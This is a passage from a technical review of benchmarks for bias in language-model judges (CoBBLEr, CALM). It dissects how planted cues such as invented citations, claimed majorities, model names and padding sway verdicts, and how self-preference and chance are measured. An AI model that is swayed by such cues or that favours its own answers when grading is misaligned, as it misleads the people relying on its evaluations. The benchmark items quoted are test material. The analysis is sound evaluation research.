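| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
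| Cohere | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| InstructGPT | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Alpaca 13B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

ChatGPT and Cohere reacted to the content of the extra sentence. Their scores fell to zero when it said that nobody preferred the system, and a remark that the system liked oranges and apples hardly affected them. Vicuna scored about 0.8 whether the sentence said that 85% of people preferred a system, that nobody did, or that the system liked fruit. Koo and colleagues suggest that Vicuna attended to the words around the name and not to the number. The attentional score points to an even simpler explanation, that Vicuna picked whichever system the sentence mentioned. Calling this a bandwagon effect is misleading, and the same may be true of Alpaca and InstructGPT.

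### The 40% average and the missing replies

CoBBLEr reports bias in about 40% of comparisons, but this does not mean that bias changed 40% of the verdicts. The plain average over all nine columns of the results table and all 16 judges is 0.32, and judges choosing at random would still average 0.27 on the same columns. An ideal judge would score lower, but not zero, because the neutral score for salience is 0.5 and a strong model should often prefer its own answers.

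The averages also include judges that mostly failed to reply in the required form. LLaMA gave valid replies to 22% of the plain prompts and 3% of those with a claimed majority. Its first-position score is still 0.61, which is only possible if the score is a share of the valid replies. Its bandwagon score of 0.0 looks as good as GPT-4's but is based on only the 3% of prompts it answered validly. OLMo and Koala gave valid replies about a quarter of the time. Koo and colleagues suspect that these models lacked the training to follow instructions, since they often repeated the prompt or continued one of the answers. They argue that a model that cannot produce a valid verdict isn't fit to be a judge. That is a fair point, but it is a reason to drop such models from the averages.

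The prompts may be partly responsible for the invalid replies. When real names replaced the aliases, the prompt still required the reply "System _ is better", though no answer's label began with "System" any more. Under this prompt, OpenAssistant's share of valid replies fell from 80% to 32%, and Falcon's from 72% to 46%.

In another appendix test, the judges could declare a tie. GPT-4 did so in 1% of cases and ChatGPT never did, but Vicuna did in 99%, Alpaca in 95% and InstructGPT in 88%. Koo and colleagues regard these results as unusable, which is why their main test offered only two options. But the results suggest that some judges had no real preference in most pairs. If so, their order bias is the way they break ties, and it matters less when one answer is clearly better.

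Larger judges were not reliably less biased. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the first-position score fell from 0.98 for the smallest to 0.47 for the largest, but the largest also gave far fewer valid replies. Vicuna's score fell from 0.58 at 7 billion parameters to 0.32 at 13 billion, then rose to 0.95 at 33 billion.

### Self-preference and length

GPT-4 picked its own answer in 78% of cases and ChatGPT in 58%, compared with 24% for random choice. Koo and colleagues give two arguments that the quality of the two models' answers could explain only part of this preference.

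The first is that several judges cannot all be right to prefer themselves. GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged the same pool of answers, so if both ranked themselves first, at least one must be favouring itself. But their scores of 78% and 58% do not show that both did. If GPT-4 is the best of the 15 models and ChatGPT is somewhat above the middle, fair judges would produce roughly these scores. Only comparisons between GPT-4's answers and ChatGPT's can reveal a contradiction, and the overall scores average these with all the other comparisons.

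Their other argument relies on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. All the models' answers scored between about 0.81 and 0.86, so Koo and colleagues conclude that the answers were nearly equal in quality. But the human raters in the same study agreed with one another well above chance about which answers were better, so BERTScore is more likely too coarse to detect the differences.

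Showing real names reduced GPT-4's self-preference score from 0.78 to 0.06, but this may not mean that GPT-4 favored its own answers less. Pairs that show order bias do not count towards self-preference, and 79% of GPT-4's pairs showed order bias when names were visible. Unless the pairs that included its own answers were very different from the rest, a high score was hardly possible.

In CoBBLEr's results, the effect of length is hard to separate from quality and self-preference. GPT-4 chose the longer answer 56% of the time overall, 71% for answers by large models and 46% for answers by small models. ChatGPT's figures for large and small models were 84% and 56%. Koo and colleagues describe the deviations as small, but GPT-4's figure is above 50% for large models and below it for small ones. A simple preference for length should push both above 50%. It seems more plausible that large models'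 longer answers contained more that was worth reading, or that large models wrote longer answers and GPT-4 preferred them for other reasons. When GPT-4 preferred its own answer, that answer was the longer one 64% of the time (75% for ChatGPT), but interpreting this requires knowing how often GPT-4's answers were longer to begin with.

### How human raters compared

Koo and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In one, six workers each ranked 13 models' answers to all 50 questions from best to worst. For each judge, they ranked the models by the number of pairwise comparisons each had won, then compared these rankings with the workers' using rank-biased overlap (RBO).

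RBO measures how similar two ranked lists are, with more weight on the top. For every depth d, it takes the number X(d) of items that appear in the top d of both lists and divides it by d. It then adds up these shares with shrinking weights:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × X(d)/d, with d running from 1 to 13

Koo and colleagues set p to about 0.8, which puts 86% of the weight on the top five places. If two raters differ only in the order of the best two answers, the overlap at depth 1 is zero and the score drops by 0.2. Swapping the last two answers instead lowers the score by about 0.001.

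The average RBO was 0.54 between two human raters and 0.44 between a human rater and a judge. RBO is not a percentage of agreement, although Koo and colleagues describe the second figure as 44% agreement. Two random rankings of 13 answers share d/13 of their top d answers on average, which by the formula above gives an RBO of about 0.31. Average RBO was therefore 0.23 above chance between humans and 0.13 above chance between humans and judges. The gap between the best judges and the humans was small. Judges with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 0.48, while the two human raters who agreed least scored 0.47 with each other.

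In the first version of the paper, Koo and colleagues reported the opposite result, with agreement of 0.478 among humans and 0.496 between humans and judges. That version compared each judge with the combined ranking of all six raters. Combining rankings averages out individual differences, so a judge can agree with the group more than its members agree with one another. The final version is fairer because it compares judges with individual raters, just as it compares humans with one another.

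The other study tested people for four of the biases. For each bias, 75 workers in groups of three compared 15 pairs of answers twice. The second time, either the answers appeared in reverse order or the added sentence named the other system.

| | Order (first / last) | Salience | Bandwagon | Attentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
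| Average of the 16 judges | 0.35 / 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Random choice | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The final paper prints only the higher of the two human order scores, 0.20, next to Vicuna's 0.32. Both scores together show that people had almost no order bias, favouring the first answer by just 0.02, less than any judge discussed above. But they were inconsistent, changing their choice in 38% of pairs when the order changed.

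Koo and colleagues' conclusion that humans are less biased than the average LLM judge holds for bandwagon bias, though the human score of 0.47 is still high. It does not hold for attentional bias, where nine of the 16 judges scored lower than the humans. Vicuna, which Koo and colleagues chose for the comparison, was among the worst judges. GPT-4 scored 0.0 on both tests, much better than the humans. The workers earned $2.50 for 30 comparisons, and some may have used the extra sentence as a shortcut.

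### Later experiments on CoBBLEr

Developers of new judge models have used CoBBLEr to show that their models are less biased. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) introduced FLAMe, a family of Google models trained on human ratings of text quality, and reported an average bias of 0.13 for FLAMe and 0.31 for GPT-4. It averaged six biases, after adding the first and last scores for order bias and converting salience to its distance from 0.5. Random choice scored 0.30 by this method, slightly better than GPT-4. More than four fifths of GPT-4's total comes from its scores for compassion fade (0.79) and egocentric bias (0.78), the two biases that are hardest to interpret. On order bias, where the measure is clearest, FLAMe still did better than GPT-4 (0.08 against 0.23).

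Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, ran the suite on newer models. Bandwagon scores were 0.098 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.086 for GPT-4o and 0.081 for Claude 3 Opus, but 0.877 for GPT-3.5, which is close to what Koo and colleagues had found for ChatGPT. By 2024, a bare claim about what most people believe no longer swayed the strongest commercial models much. The paper's averages are less informative because they include the raw salience score, which adds 0.5 to a neutral judge's total and nothing to the total of a judge that always prefers short answers. Their own 70-billion-parameter model averaged 0.214 against GPT-4 Turbo's 0.228, a lead too small to mean much under this scoring.

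Sumita and colleagues used CoBBLEr to test two remedies developed for human crowd workers. One warns the judge about the bias. The other asks the judge what most people would answer, on the theory that people judge more soberly when they predict others' choices than when they make their own. The warning reduced the biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while asking about other people had little effect. The second remedy seems an odd choice for bandwagon bias, because the prompt for that test already contains a claim about what most people think.

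Warnings have helped newer judges only in some cases. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a warning on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4, using other datasets and seven biases. It helped most with invented citations, where Claude Opus 4.6 went from 78.8% to 90.6% correct verdicts and Gemma 4 from 51.0% to 74.8%. But in 7 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, the judge did worse with the warning. All three did slightly worse on attractive formatting. Having the judge criticise its first verdict and then decide again helped in 20 of the 21 combinations.

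The gain on citations may overstate how useful the warning is. Yin and colleagues attached invented citations only to wrong answers and gave the correct answers none. A judge that responded to the warning by distrusting every citation would score well on this test, but it would mark down good answers that cite real sources.

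## CALM: how biasing cues are added to answers and prompts

CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases) compares a judge's verdicts before and after its prompt is altered. To alter thousands of prompts without human writers, Ye and colleagues used both model-written changes and fixed templates. Several of their choices, and some defects in the released files, limit what the tests can detect.

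### The prompt before and after

The verdict on a comparison prompt P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂) is y = LLM(P), and the verdict on the perturbed prompt P̂ is ŷ = LLM(P̂). The perturbation g can alter the instruction I as well as an answer:

ŷ = LLM(g(I), Q, R₁, R₂)

When the judge scores a single answer, the prompt is (I, Q, R) and y is a number. R₁ is often the wrong answer in Ye and colleagues' table of definitions, but Lukassen and colleagues always use R₁ for the better answer.

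Ye and colleagues require g to preserve the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning, while changing the answer noticeably enough for a bias to show. For the changes that a model writes, they borrowed from constitutional AI, in which a model revises text according to written principles. Each bias has its own set of principles, given as a prompt. Five human raters approved at least nine in ten of the rewrites they checked.

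CALM's notation doesn't describe every change exactly. Swapping the answers gives (I, Q, R₂, R₁), which alters neither an answer nor the instruction. Model names replace labels around the answers as well as in the instruction. Notes about majorities, food and identity count as changes to the instruction, I, and Ye and colleagues describe adding them to the system prompt, but in their printed templates the notes come last, after both answers. This position may matter because the notes are outside the markers that enclose the answers. They read as if they came from whoever set the task, so a model trained to follow instructions may give them weight.

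### Three sets of questions

The fact-related set has 500 questions with definite answers: 150 school maths word problems from GSM8K, 150 harder competition problems from MATH, and 200 school science questions from ScienceQA. These datasets contain only one official answer per question, so Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write two new answers from it. Both had to be accurate, complete and about the same length, but the better one had to be more satisfying to the user, more coherent and clearer.

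One GSM8K question asks for the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book. Both answers reach $1 by the same steps, but the better one uses plain sentences, while the worse one uses slang and ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude". For a ScienceQA question about a zoo visit, GPT-4-Turbo used formal language instead, describing a longer walk to the storks as "an elongated duration of ambulation". In both cases, it made the answer worse by changing the style and left the reasoning intact. This matches the paper's description of the worse answers as having complete reasoning, but the prompt asked for answers that lack logical coherence.

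Because the two answers are equally long, any difference in length comes from the padding. The quality gap is also easy to see, since the 2026 LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested picked the better answer in 94 to 98% of these pairs before any cue was present. But an answer that is better only in style can lose its whole advantage when a rewrite changes the style. GPT-4-Turbo was also one of CALM's six judges, but this should do little harm here because it wrote both answers, so a preference for its own text would not favour either.

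For the more varied alignment set, Ye and colleagues took 100 questions from each of five public datasets and kept 439 after filtering. Developers use such datasets for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. CALM takes the preferred answer as the better one and the rejected answer as the worse, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote nothing for this set. The question about the distance to Paris comes from Truthy-DPO, one of the five datasets. The others cover general tasks, Python code and role play. Some of the role play is sexual, so a few judges refuse some items.

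The preferred and rejected answers differ much more in some pairs of this set than in others. One question is just "Write a brief sentence." The preferred answer takes four steps to write about a cat jumping on a table, while the rejected one asks what the task is. In another pair, both answers translate a Turkish sentence correctly and differ mainly in how they justify the translation. Lukassen and colleagues caution that some rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. Their 2026 LLM judges agreed with the labels in only 72 to 80% of cases.

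The refinement-aware set is used in only one test. It has 150 questions from CommonsenseQA, 150 from the question-and-answer site Quora and 200 from TruthfulQA. Ye and colleagues wanted open-ended questions whose answers would improve with revision, but one of their samples asks when the Declaration of Independence was signed, and revision would do little to improve that answer.

| Test | What changes | Source of the change | Question set | Items in the paper |
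|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | The worse answer becomes longer | GPT-4-Turbo | Fact-related | 500 |
| Fallacy oversight | The better answer's reasoning becomes nonsense | GPT-4-Turbo | Fact-related | 500 |
| Sentiment | One answer takes on an emotional tone | GPT-4-Turbo | Fact-related | 500 |
| Authority | One answer gains an invented citation | GPT-4-Turbo | Alignment | 150 |
| Position | The answers swap places | Template | Alignment | 439 |
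| Compassion fade | Model names replace "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" | Template | Alignment | 439 |
| Bandwagon | A sentence claims a majority for one answer | Template | Alignment | 150 |
| Distraction | A note gives an irrelevant fact about one assistant | Template | Alignment | 439 |
| Diversity | A note gives one assistant an identity | Template | Alignment | 150 |
| Chain of thought | The judge has to solve the question first | Different instruction | Alignment | 439 |
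| Self-enhancement | The judge scores its own answers and those of others | No added cue | Alignment | 150 |
| Refinement awareness | The judge sees how a model revised the answer | Conversation history | Refinement-aware | 500 |

Tests that rewrite an answer generally use the fact-related set, and tests that leave its wording alone use the alignment set, whose real user questions cover more topics. The table lists the chain-of-thought test under the alignment set, but Ye and colleagues place it on the fact-related set in their appendix. The table is probably right, because they report accuracies of 56 to 75% for this test, and Lukassen and colleagues later measured 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the alignment set and 86% on the fact-related set.

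### Cues that a model writes

Four biases need a cue that fits the content of the answer, so a model has to write the cue separately for each answer. Ye and colleagues say this model is GPT-4o in their overview diagram but GPT-4-Turbo in the appendix. Lukassen and colleagues, who worked with the released files, also name GPT-4-Turbo, at temperature 0.7.

For verbosity, Ye and colleagues prompted GPT-4-Turbo to pad an answer with on-topic but redundant sentences, without adding information or changing the style. They padded only the worse answer, so the test shows whether extra length can make the judge choose an answer it had rejected. They also varied how much longer the answer became.

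For fallacy oversight, CALM uses GPT-4-Turbo to make the reasoning of the better answer "as convoluted and incorrect as possible" while keeping the conclusion. In the pen question, the rewritten answer starts "in the realm of quantum shopping", divides a price by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale and still arrives at $1. A judge that correctly switches to the other answer has noticed absurd reasoning, but it might still miss a dropped minus sign or a plausible but invalid step. The toy example in CALM's definitions, that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits, is a much subtler error.

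For sentiment bias, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, keeping the content, conclusion and length the same. In the appendix, Ye and colleagues mention rewriting only the better answer, but they report results for rewrites of both answers, and the released files contain both.

Authority bias uses three prompts, all of which supply GPT-4-Turbo with a template to fill in:

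- A book reference has an invented author, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title, a topic and a page number.
- A web address is assembled from the answer's topic and keywords.
- A quotation is credited to a famous politician or scientist in an interview between 1900 and 2022.

CALM then adds the citation in brackets at the end of the answer and leaves the answer's own words unchanged. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026) makes a similar division between edits to an answer's prose and changes that leave the prose alone. It counts only padding and tone as edits to the prose, but it puts citation markers inside the answer, at places that a model picks.

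### An arithmetic answer with three cues

Ye and colleagues illustrate padding and citations with the same maths question, which asks for the dot product of the vectors (−3, 5) and (−2, 1). Both assistants correctly answer 11, which is (−3) × (−2) + 5 × 1. Assistant A explains that the method is to multiply matching elements and add the products, while Assistant B talks about "top numbers" and "bottom numbers". A is meant to be the better answer, and the perturbations change only B, so an unbiased judge should prefer A throughout.

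The padded version of B's terse first step opens with "First, let's look at the top numbers, ya know?" and explains that a negative times a negative is always positive. At least in this illustration, GPT-4-Turbo broke its instructions, since B is now much chattier and the rule about negatives is arguably new information. If a judge then assessed B differently, the slang or the explanation could be responsible as well as the length.

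The fake citation is a cleaner change. It credits B's sum to "Smith, J. (2020). Understanding Basic Arithmetic", page 45, and adds nothing that would help a reader check the result. However, the actual authority test should contain no such item, because it draws on the alignment set, not the maths questions.

The paper has no angry version of the dot product answer, but Lukassen and colleagues print one for a comparable GSM8K question. A blue car costs $100, a red car is 40% cheaper, and the user wants to know the price of both together. The angry version of the better answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" but still correctly gives $60 for the red car and $160 in total. It is also full of exclamations, much like the slangy style that GPT-4-Turbo used to make the pen answer worse. This moves the better answer's style towards the worse one's, so if a judge marks it down,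 it is hard to tell whether the cause is the anger or the sloppy writing.

### Cues from fixed templates

The other five perturbations use the same wording for every item, so they take little effort to create and are easy to reproduce. To test position bias, Ye and colleagues swapped the two answers. They also rotated three and four answers through the positions and counted an item as inconsistent if the judge's choice changed in any of the orders. With more orders, the judge has more chances to be inconsistent, so a lower score with four answers does not by itself prove a stronger bias. The printed prompts for three and four answers also still describe "two AI assistants".

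To test for compassion fade, CALM replaces "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names throughout the prompt, including in the line that specifies the verdict format. For bandwagon bias, it adds a sentence stating that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people believe one assistant is better. For distraction, it adds a note that one assistant loves pasta with homemade tomato sauce and enjoys French macarons and Japanese matcha ice cream. Ye and colleagues attached this note to the better and the worse answer in turn.

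For diversity bias, the template printed in the CALM paper reads "Assistant A's true identity is", followed by one of the six groups. Lukassen and colleagues write that they kept CALM's template unchanged, but their example reads "Assistant A identifies as Black", so the released code probably differs from the paper. The difference is small, but "true identity" suggests that something had been hidden, which might by itself affect a judge.

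CALM's standard instruction includes warnings about order, length and names, but not about majorities, irrelevant facts, identities, citations or tone. A judge influenced by a model's name is disobeying an explicit instruction, while a judge influenced by a claimed majority has only failed to infer that it should ignore the claim. Comparisons between scores on different tests need to account for this difference.

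### Why two biases need scores

For self-enhancement and refinement awareness, Ye and colleagues have judges score answers instead of comparing them, and explain only that comparison is hard to apply to these biases. For self-enhancement, the likely reason is that a judge may prefer its own answer because it is better, whereas several judges can score the same text. In this test, each model answered 150 alignment questions, then scored its own answers and those of the other models.

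The scoring prompt for this test uses a scale from 1 to 10 and includes a reference answer, which counts as an 8. An answer with substantial factual errors can get at most 2, and only an answer that clearly surpasses the reference can get 9 or 10. The alignment set has no official answers, so the reference is presumably the preferred answer.

To test refinement awareness, CALM has the judge score the same revised text with and without the conversation that led to it. The test compares scores to see whether the conversation made a difference, because there is no second answer to choose. The model also scores its first draft.

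The prompt for this test reuses the 1-to-10 scale, which mentions a reference answer, but doesn't include one. In the printed example, the question is where a man who has to dig a well might be living. When GPT-4o saw the conversation, it gave the revised answer an 8 and wrote that the answer did not exceed "the reference answer in quality", though it had no reference answer. Ye and colleagues had used comparison for most tests because they wanted to avoid scoring without a reference.

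### What the released files contained

When Lukassen and colleagues reused CALM in October 2026, they found several mismatches between the paper and the released data, and some choices the paper did not specify. Their repairs are listed below.

| In CALM's paper or files | Repair |
|---|---|
| The better answer always comes first in the released data, and the paper reports no shuffling | Shuffled the order so that the better answer comes first in half of the items |
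| Most released citations belong to other items | Generated all citations anew with CALM's prompts, model and temperature |
| The prompt for quotations asks for no quoted words, though almost all released quotations have them | Added a slot for the words |
| Tone rewrites exist for 150 items (50 per source dataset), not for 500 | Used the 150 |
| The bandwagon and diversity tests use 150 of the 439 alignment items, without saying which | Used all 439 |
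| The paper does not specify which answer the claimed majority favours | Always the worse answer |
| The paper does not specify which answer gets the citation | Each answer in turn |
| The paper does not specify which assistant the identity note names | Each assistant in turn, plus a control note ("Software engineer") |
| The paper does not specify which model names it used | A strong current model for the worse answer and an older, weaker one for the better answer |
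| Only the worse answer is padded | Padded the better answer too, as a separate test |
| The released data has no items with three or four answers | Left that test out |

The fixed order could also distort tests other than the position test. If the better answer is always Assistant A's and a cue supports Assistant B, a judge that favours first answers will resist the cue partly because of that preference, while one that favours last answers will look more easily swayed by the cue than it is. Ye and colleagues may have shuffled the answers in their experiments without mentioning it, but there is no sign of that in the released data.

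The misplaced citations are a more serious problem for the test that uses them. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the citations got mixed up after GPT-4-Turbo had generated them. If CALM's judges were given the same file, many answers ended with a reference to an unrelated subject, and a judge could reasonably mark them down for it. The test would then measure how judges react to mismatched citations as well as to cited authority. Even citations that match the question can be odd. For a question about the life cycle of a bird, the newly generated quotation describes leaving the nest as a metaphor for autonomy and is attributed to Nelson Mandela in 1994.

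The missing information about placement matters because a cue can change a verdict only by pushing the judge toward the answer it would otherwise reject. If a judge penalizes citations, a fake citation on the worse answer leaves its verdict unchanged, and the judge looks unbiased. The bias shows only if the citation is on the better answer, whereas a bias in favor of citations shows only if it is on the worse one. In CALM, the padding is always on the worse answer, and so are the citation and the claimed majority in the paper's examples. These tests therefore detect judges that favor a cue but mostly miss judges that penalize it.

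Lukassen and colleagues tested citations, padding and identity notes on both answers. They added claims of majority support only to the worse answer, assuming that such a claim can only help the answer it names. That assumption is sensible, but the test would miss a judge that reacts against popular opinion. The test of model names has a similar limit. Each prompt pairs a strong name, such as Claude Opus 5.5, with a weak one, such as Llama-2-7B, so a changed verdict could come from favoring the strong name or penalizing the weak one.

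The repaired suite has 13,251 perturbed prompts made from 972 original ones. Assigning each of six identities to each assistant in turn on 439 questions produces 5,268 of them, about two fifths of the total, which is one reason to report each test separately. The released fact-related file has 533 items, 33 more than in the paper, but only 500 have padded and broken versions.

Lukassen and colleagues reused CALM's tone rewrites, broken reasoning and padding of the worse answers unchanged. They also generated padding and citations of their own, which no human raters checked. The role-play dataset is now harder to trace because access to its page had been restricted by October 2026.

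## Metrics: robustness, consistency and correction for chance

CALM collects three verdicts per item. The judge gives y on the original prompt, ŷ on the prompt with the cue, and y′ when it reads the original prompt again. Ye and colleagues compute two rates from these verdicts, where N is the number of items and 1(…) equals 1 if the two verdicts being compared match and 0 if they don't.

RR = (1/N) × Σ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

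CR = (1/N) × Σ 1(y′ᵢ = yᵢ)

The robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added. The consistency rate (CR) is the share that stay the same when the judge reads the same prompt again.

Suppose that a judge compares ten pairs of answers, and that the cue is a sentence claiming that most people prefer Assistant B.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
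|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | B | A | A |
| Same prompt again | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | B | A | B |
| With the claim | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B | B | A |

With the claim, the verdict differs on items 3, 6 and 9, so RR is 0.7. In the repetition, the verdict differs only on item 10, so CR is 0.9.

Ye and colleagues calculate one CR for each question set, but three of their tests on the alignment set use only 150 of its 439 items. For those tests, RR covers the 150 items and CR covers all 439, so comparing the two is misleading if the 150 have a higher share of close calls than the rest. Lukassen and colleagues calculate CR separately for each test, over the same prompts as RR.

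Many papers report a "flip rate" instead, but its definition varies. In *Reliability without Validity*, the position flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places, which equals 1 − RR. *The Coin Flip Judge?* defines the flip rate as the share of repeated runs that disagree with the majority verdict, which does not equal 1 − CR. If one run in five goes against the majority, two runs picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The paper's average flip rate of 13.6% therefore means that two runs disagreed at least 13.6% of the time.

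### Accuracy improvement and the two error rates

Three of CALM's biases have measures of their own. For chain of thought, Ye and colleagues compare the judge's accuracy with and without the instruction to solve the question first:

AIR = (accuracy with chain of thought − original accuracy) / original accuracy

This accuracy improvement rate is a relative gain, so GLM-4's 7%, the highest, is a gain of 4 to 5 percentage points at an accuracy of about 69%. GPT-4-Turbo's 0.8% is two or three more correct verdicts out of 439, and a judge running at temperature 0.7 could easily gain or lose that many by chance.

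For self-enhancement and refinement awareness, the judge gives scores, and CALM divides one score by another:

Error rate (self-enhancement) = judge's score for its own answer / other judges' score for that answer − 1

Error rate (refinement awareness) = score for the revised answer with its history / score without it − 1

The first rate has the weakness mentioned earlier, that a lenient judge seems to favour itself. If a judge gives every answer one point more than other judges do, and they give its own answer a 7, its error rate is 8/7 − 1, or 14%. Similarly, a strict judge seems to be biased against itself. ChatGPT gave its own answers 5.21 on average and the other judges gave them 6.25, so its error rate is −16.6%, but it is more likely to be a harsh judge in general than to be biased against itself.

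A fair test would also check how the judge treats the answers of other models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, do this with tasks whose results a program can verify, such as code with unit tests. Let O(J, G) be the share of the criteria failed by model G's answers that judge J wrongly marks as passed. Their ratio is

O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G

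A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone has a ratio of 1. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench while judging 97% of all criteria correctly, so the ratio can be large even when mistakes are rare. The method needs verified results, which CALM's alignment set lacks.

Ranking is another way to remove leniency, because a generous judge cannot put every answer first. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, has every judge rank the full list. The main measure compares the rank a judge gives its own model's answer with the average rank that outside judges give the same answer.

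The rate for refinement awareness avoids this problem because both scores come from the same judge. It is still not corrected for chance, since Ye and colleagues do not report how much a score varies when the judge scores the same answer again. Single examples can also mislead. GPT-4o scored the answer about the well higher when it saw the history, but its average over the whole test fell from 7.44 to 7.20.

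### Why the robustness rate is not enough

In CALM's test with identity notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a robustness rate of 0.914 and GPT-4-Turbo has one of 0.855. This difference reflects random variation and doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less biased. The judges' consistency rates on the alignment set are 0.915 and 0.856, so each judge changed almost exactly as many verdicts when it read an identical prompt as when the notes were added.

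Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but does not remove it. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 50 pairs ten times at temperature 0. Two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the pairs on average, so this judge would have an RR of about 0.94 even for a cue with no effect. All the disagreement came from ten pairs, on which two runs disagreed about a third of the time.

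Comparing a judge with its own earlier verdict does not account for the judge's inconsistency either. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measures how typos and similar noise affect judges that label passages as neutral or biased. It compares each judge's labels for the clean and noisy versions of a text, and argues that this factors out the judge's inconsistency. The comparison does remove the effect of disagreements between judges. But a judge might also label the same clean text differently on a second reading, and measuring how often that happens requires running the judge on the clean text again.

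### The excess

Lukassen and colleagues subtract the changes that occur by chance from the changes that occur with the cue. They call the result the excess:

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

In the ten-item example, E is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

The excess is close to q, the share of verdicts that the cue changes, but not equal to it, because with only two possible verdicts, one that both cue and chance change ends up where it started. Let r = 1 − CR be the share that chance changes. The table shows the four possible cases if cue and chance act independently, using the example of a judge that changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance and a cue that changes 20.

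| Cue changes the verdict | Chance changes the verdict | Probability | Verdicts out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | (1 − q)(1 − r) | 72 | Same |
| Yes | No | q(1 − r) | 18 | Changed |
| No | Yes | (1 − q)r | 8 | Changed |
| Yes | Yes | qr | 2 | Same |

The tester sees 18 + 8 = 26 changed verdicts with the cue and 10 on the repetition, so E is 0.16, although the cue changed 20 verdicts. In general,

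1 − RR = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + r − 2qr

E = (q + r − 2qr) − r = q(1 − 2r) = q(2CR − 1)

E equals q for a judge that never changes its verdict by chance, but is 18% below q for a judge with a CR of 0.91. A judge that chose at random would have a CR of 0.5 and an E of zero whatever the cue, so a low E is weak evidence that a very inconsistent judge resists the cue.

Lukassen and colleagues also show that the excess does not overstate the cue's effect, even if cue and chance are not independent. If both act on a share s of the items, E is q − 2s, which cannot exceed q. Both probably act on the same close calls, which would make s larger and E smaller. The proof assumes that chance changes as many verdicts with the cue as without it. A cue that made the judge less repeatable would break this assumption, and the additional random changes would count towards the excess. A cue can also make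 a judge more repeatable, as the emotional tone in *Bias in the Loop* did.

The formula could be rearranged to estimate the effect itself, q = (CR − RR)/(2CR − 1). Lukassen and colleagues decided against this because it assumes independence and magnifies the noise of the least consistent judges. Six of their eight typed decision models also repeat more than 99.7% of their verdicts, so the correction would make almost no difference for those six.

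The idea predates their paper, which lists it as missing from CALM. Ye and colleagues' appendix to CALM reports a "Bias Impact Score" whose values are exactly CR − RR. For example, ChatGPT's score for position bias is 0.906 − 0.566 = 0.340. The score may be easy to miss because CALM's main text relies on RR and its charts show CR as a dashed line.

### The reversed rule for fallacy oversight

In the test for fallacy oversight, the judge's error is to keep its verdict. If b is the share of broken answers that the judge overlooks, the same four cases give

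RR = b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r

E = RR − (1 − CR) = RR + CR − 1 = b(2CR − 1)

GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict on 62% of these items and kept it on 38%. With a CR of 0.97, its excess is 0.38 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.35. CALM's results can be confusing here because the fallacy oversight column is headed RR but lists the share of changed verdicts, so that a higher number is better, as in the other columns.

The rule assumes that the judge originally preferred the better answer, a flaw that neither paper discusses. A judge that first chose the worse answer should stay with it once the other answer has become nonsense, but the rule counts this as an overlooked fallacy. GPT-6.1 Sol kept its verdict on 8% of the items, and it had chosen the worse answer in about 6% of cases before any perturbation. Most of its apparent oversights may therefore be correct verdicts. Counting only items that the judge got right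 at first, as JudgeBiasBench does for its own biases, would fix this.

### When an excess counts as a bias

An excess can arise by chance, especially in a small sample, so Lukassen and colleagues check for this with a permutation test. In the ten-item example, if the claim about Assistant B had no effect, the prompt with the claim would be just another repetition, and it would not matter which of the two later verdicts came from which prompt. On six items the two later verdicts are the same, so exchanging them changes nothing. The verdicts on the other four, items 3, 6, 9 and 10, can be assigned in 2⁴ = 16 equally likely ways, and in 10 of these the excess is at least 0.2 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 10/16, or about 0.63, so the excess of 0.2 is no evidence that the claim had an effect.

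The real tests have hundreds of items and often several perturbed prompts for each. A question in the bandwagon test, for instance, comes with four claimed majorities, so any of five later verdicts could play the part of the repetition. There are too many combinations to list, so Lukassen and colleagues draw B = 10,000 at random:

p = (1 + number of draws with an excess at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

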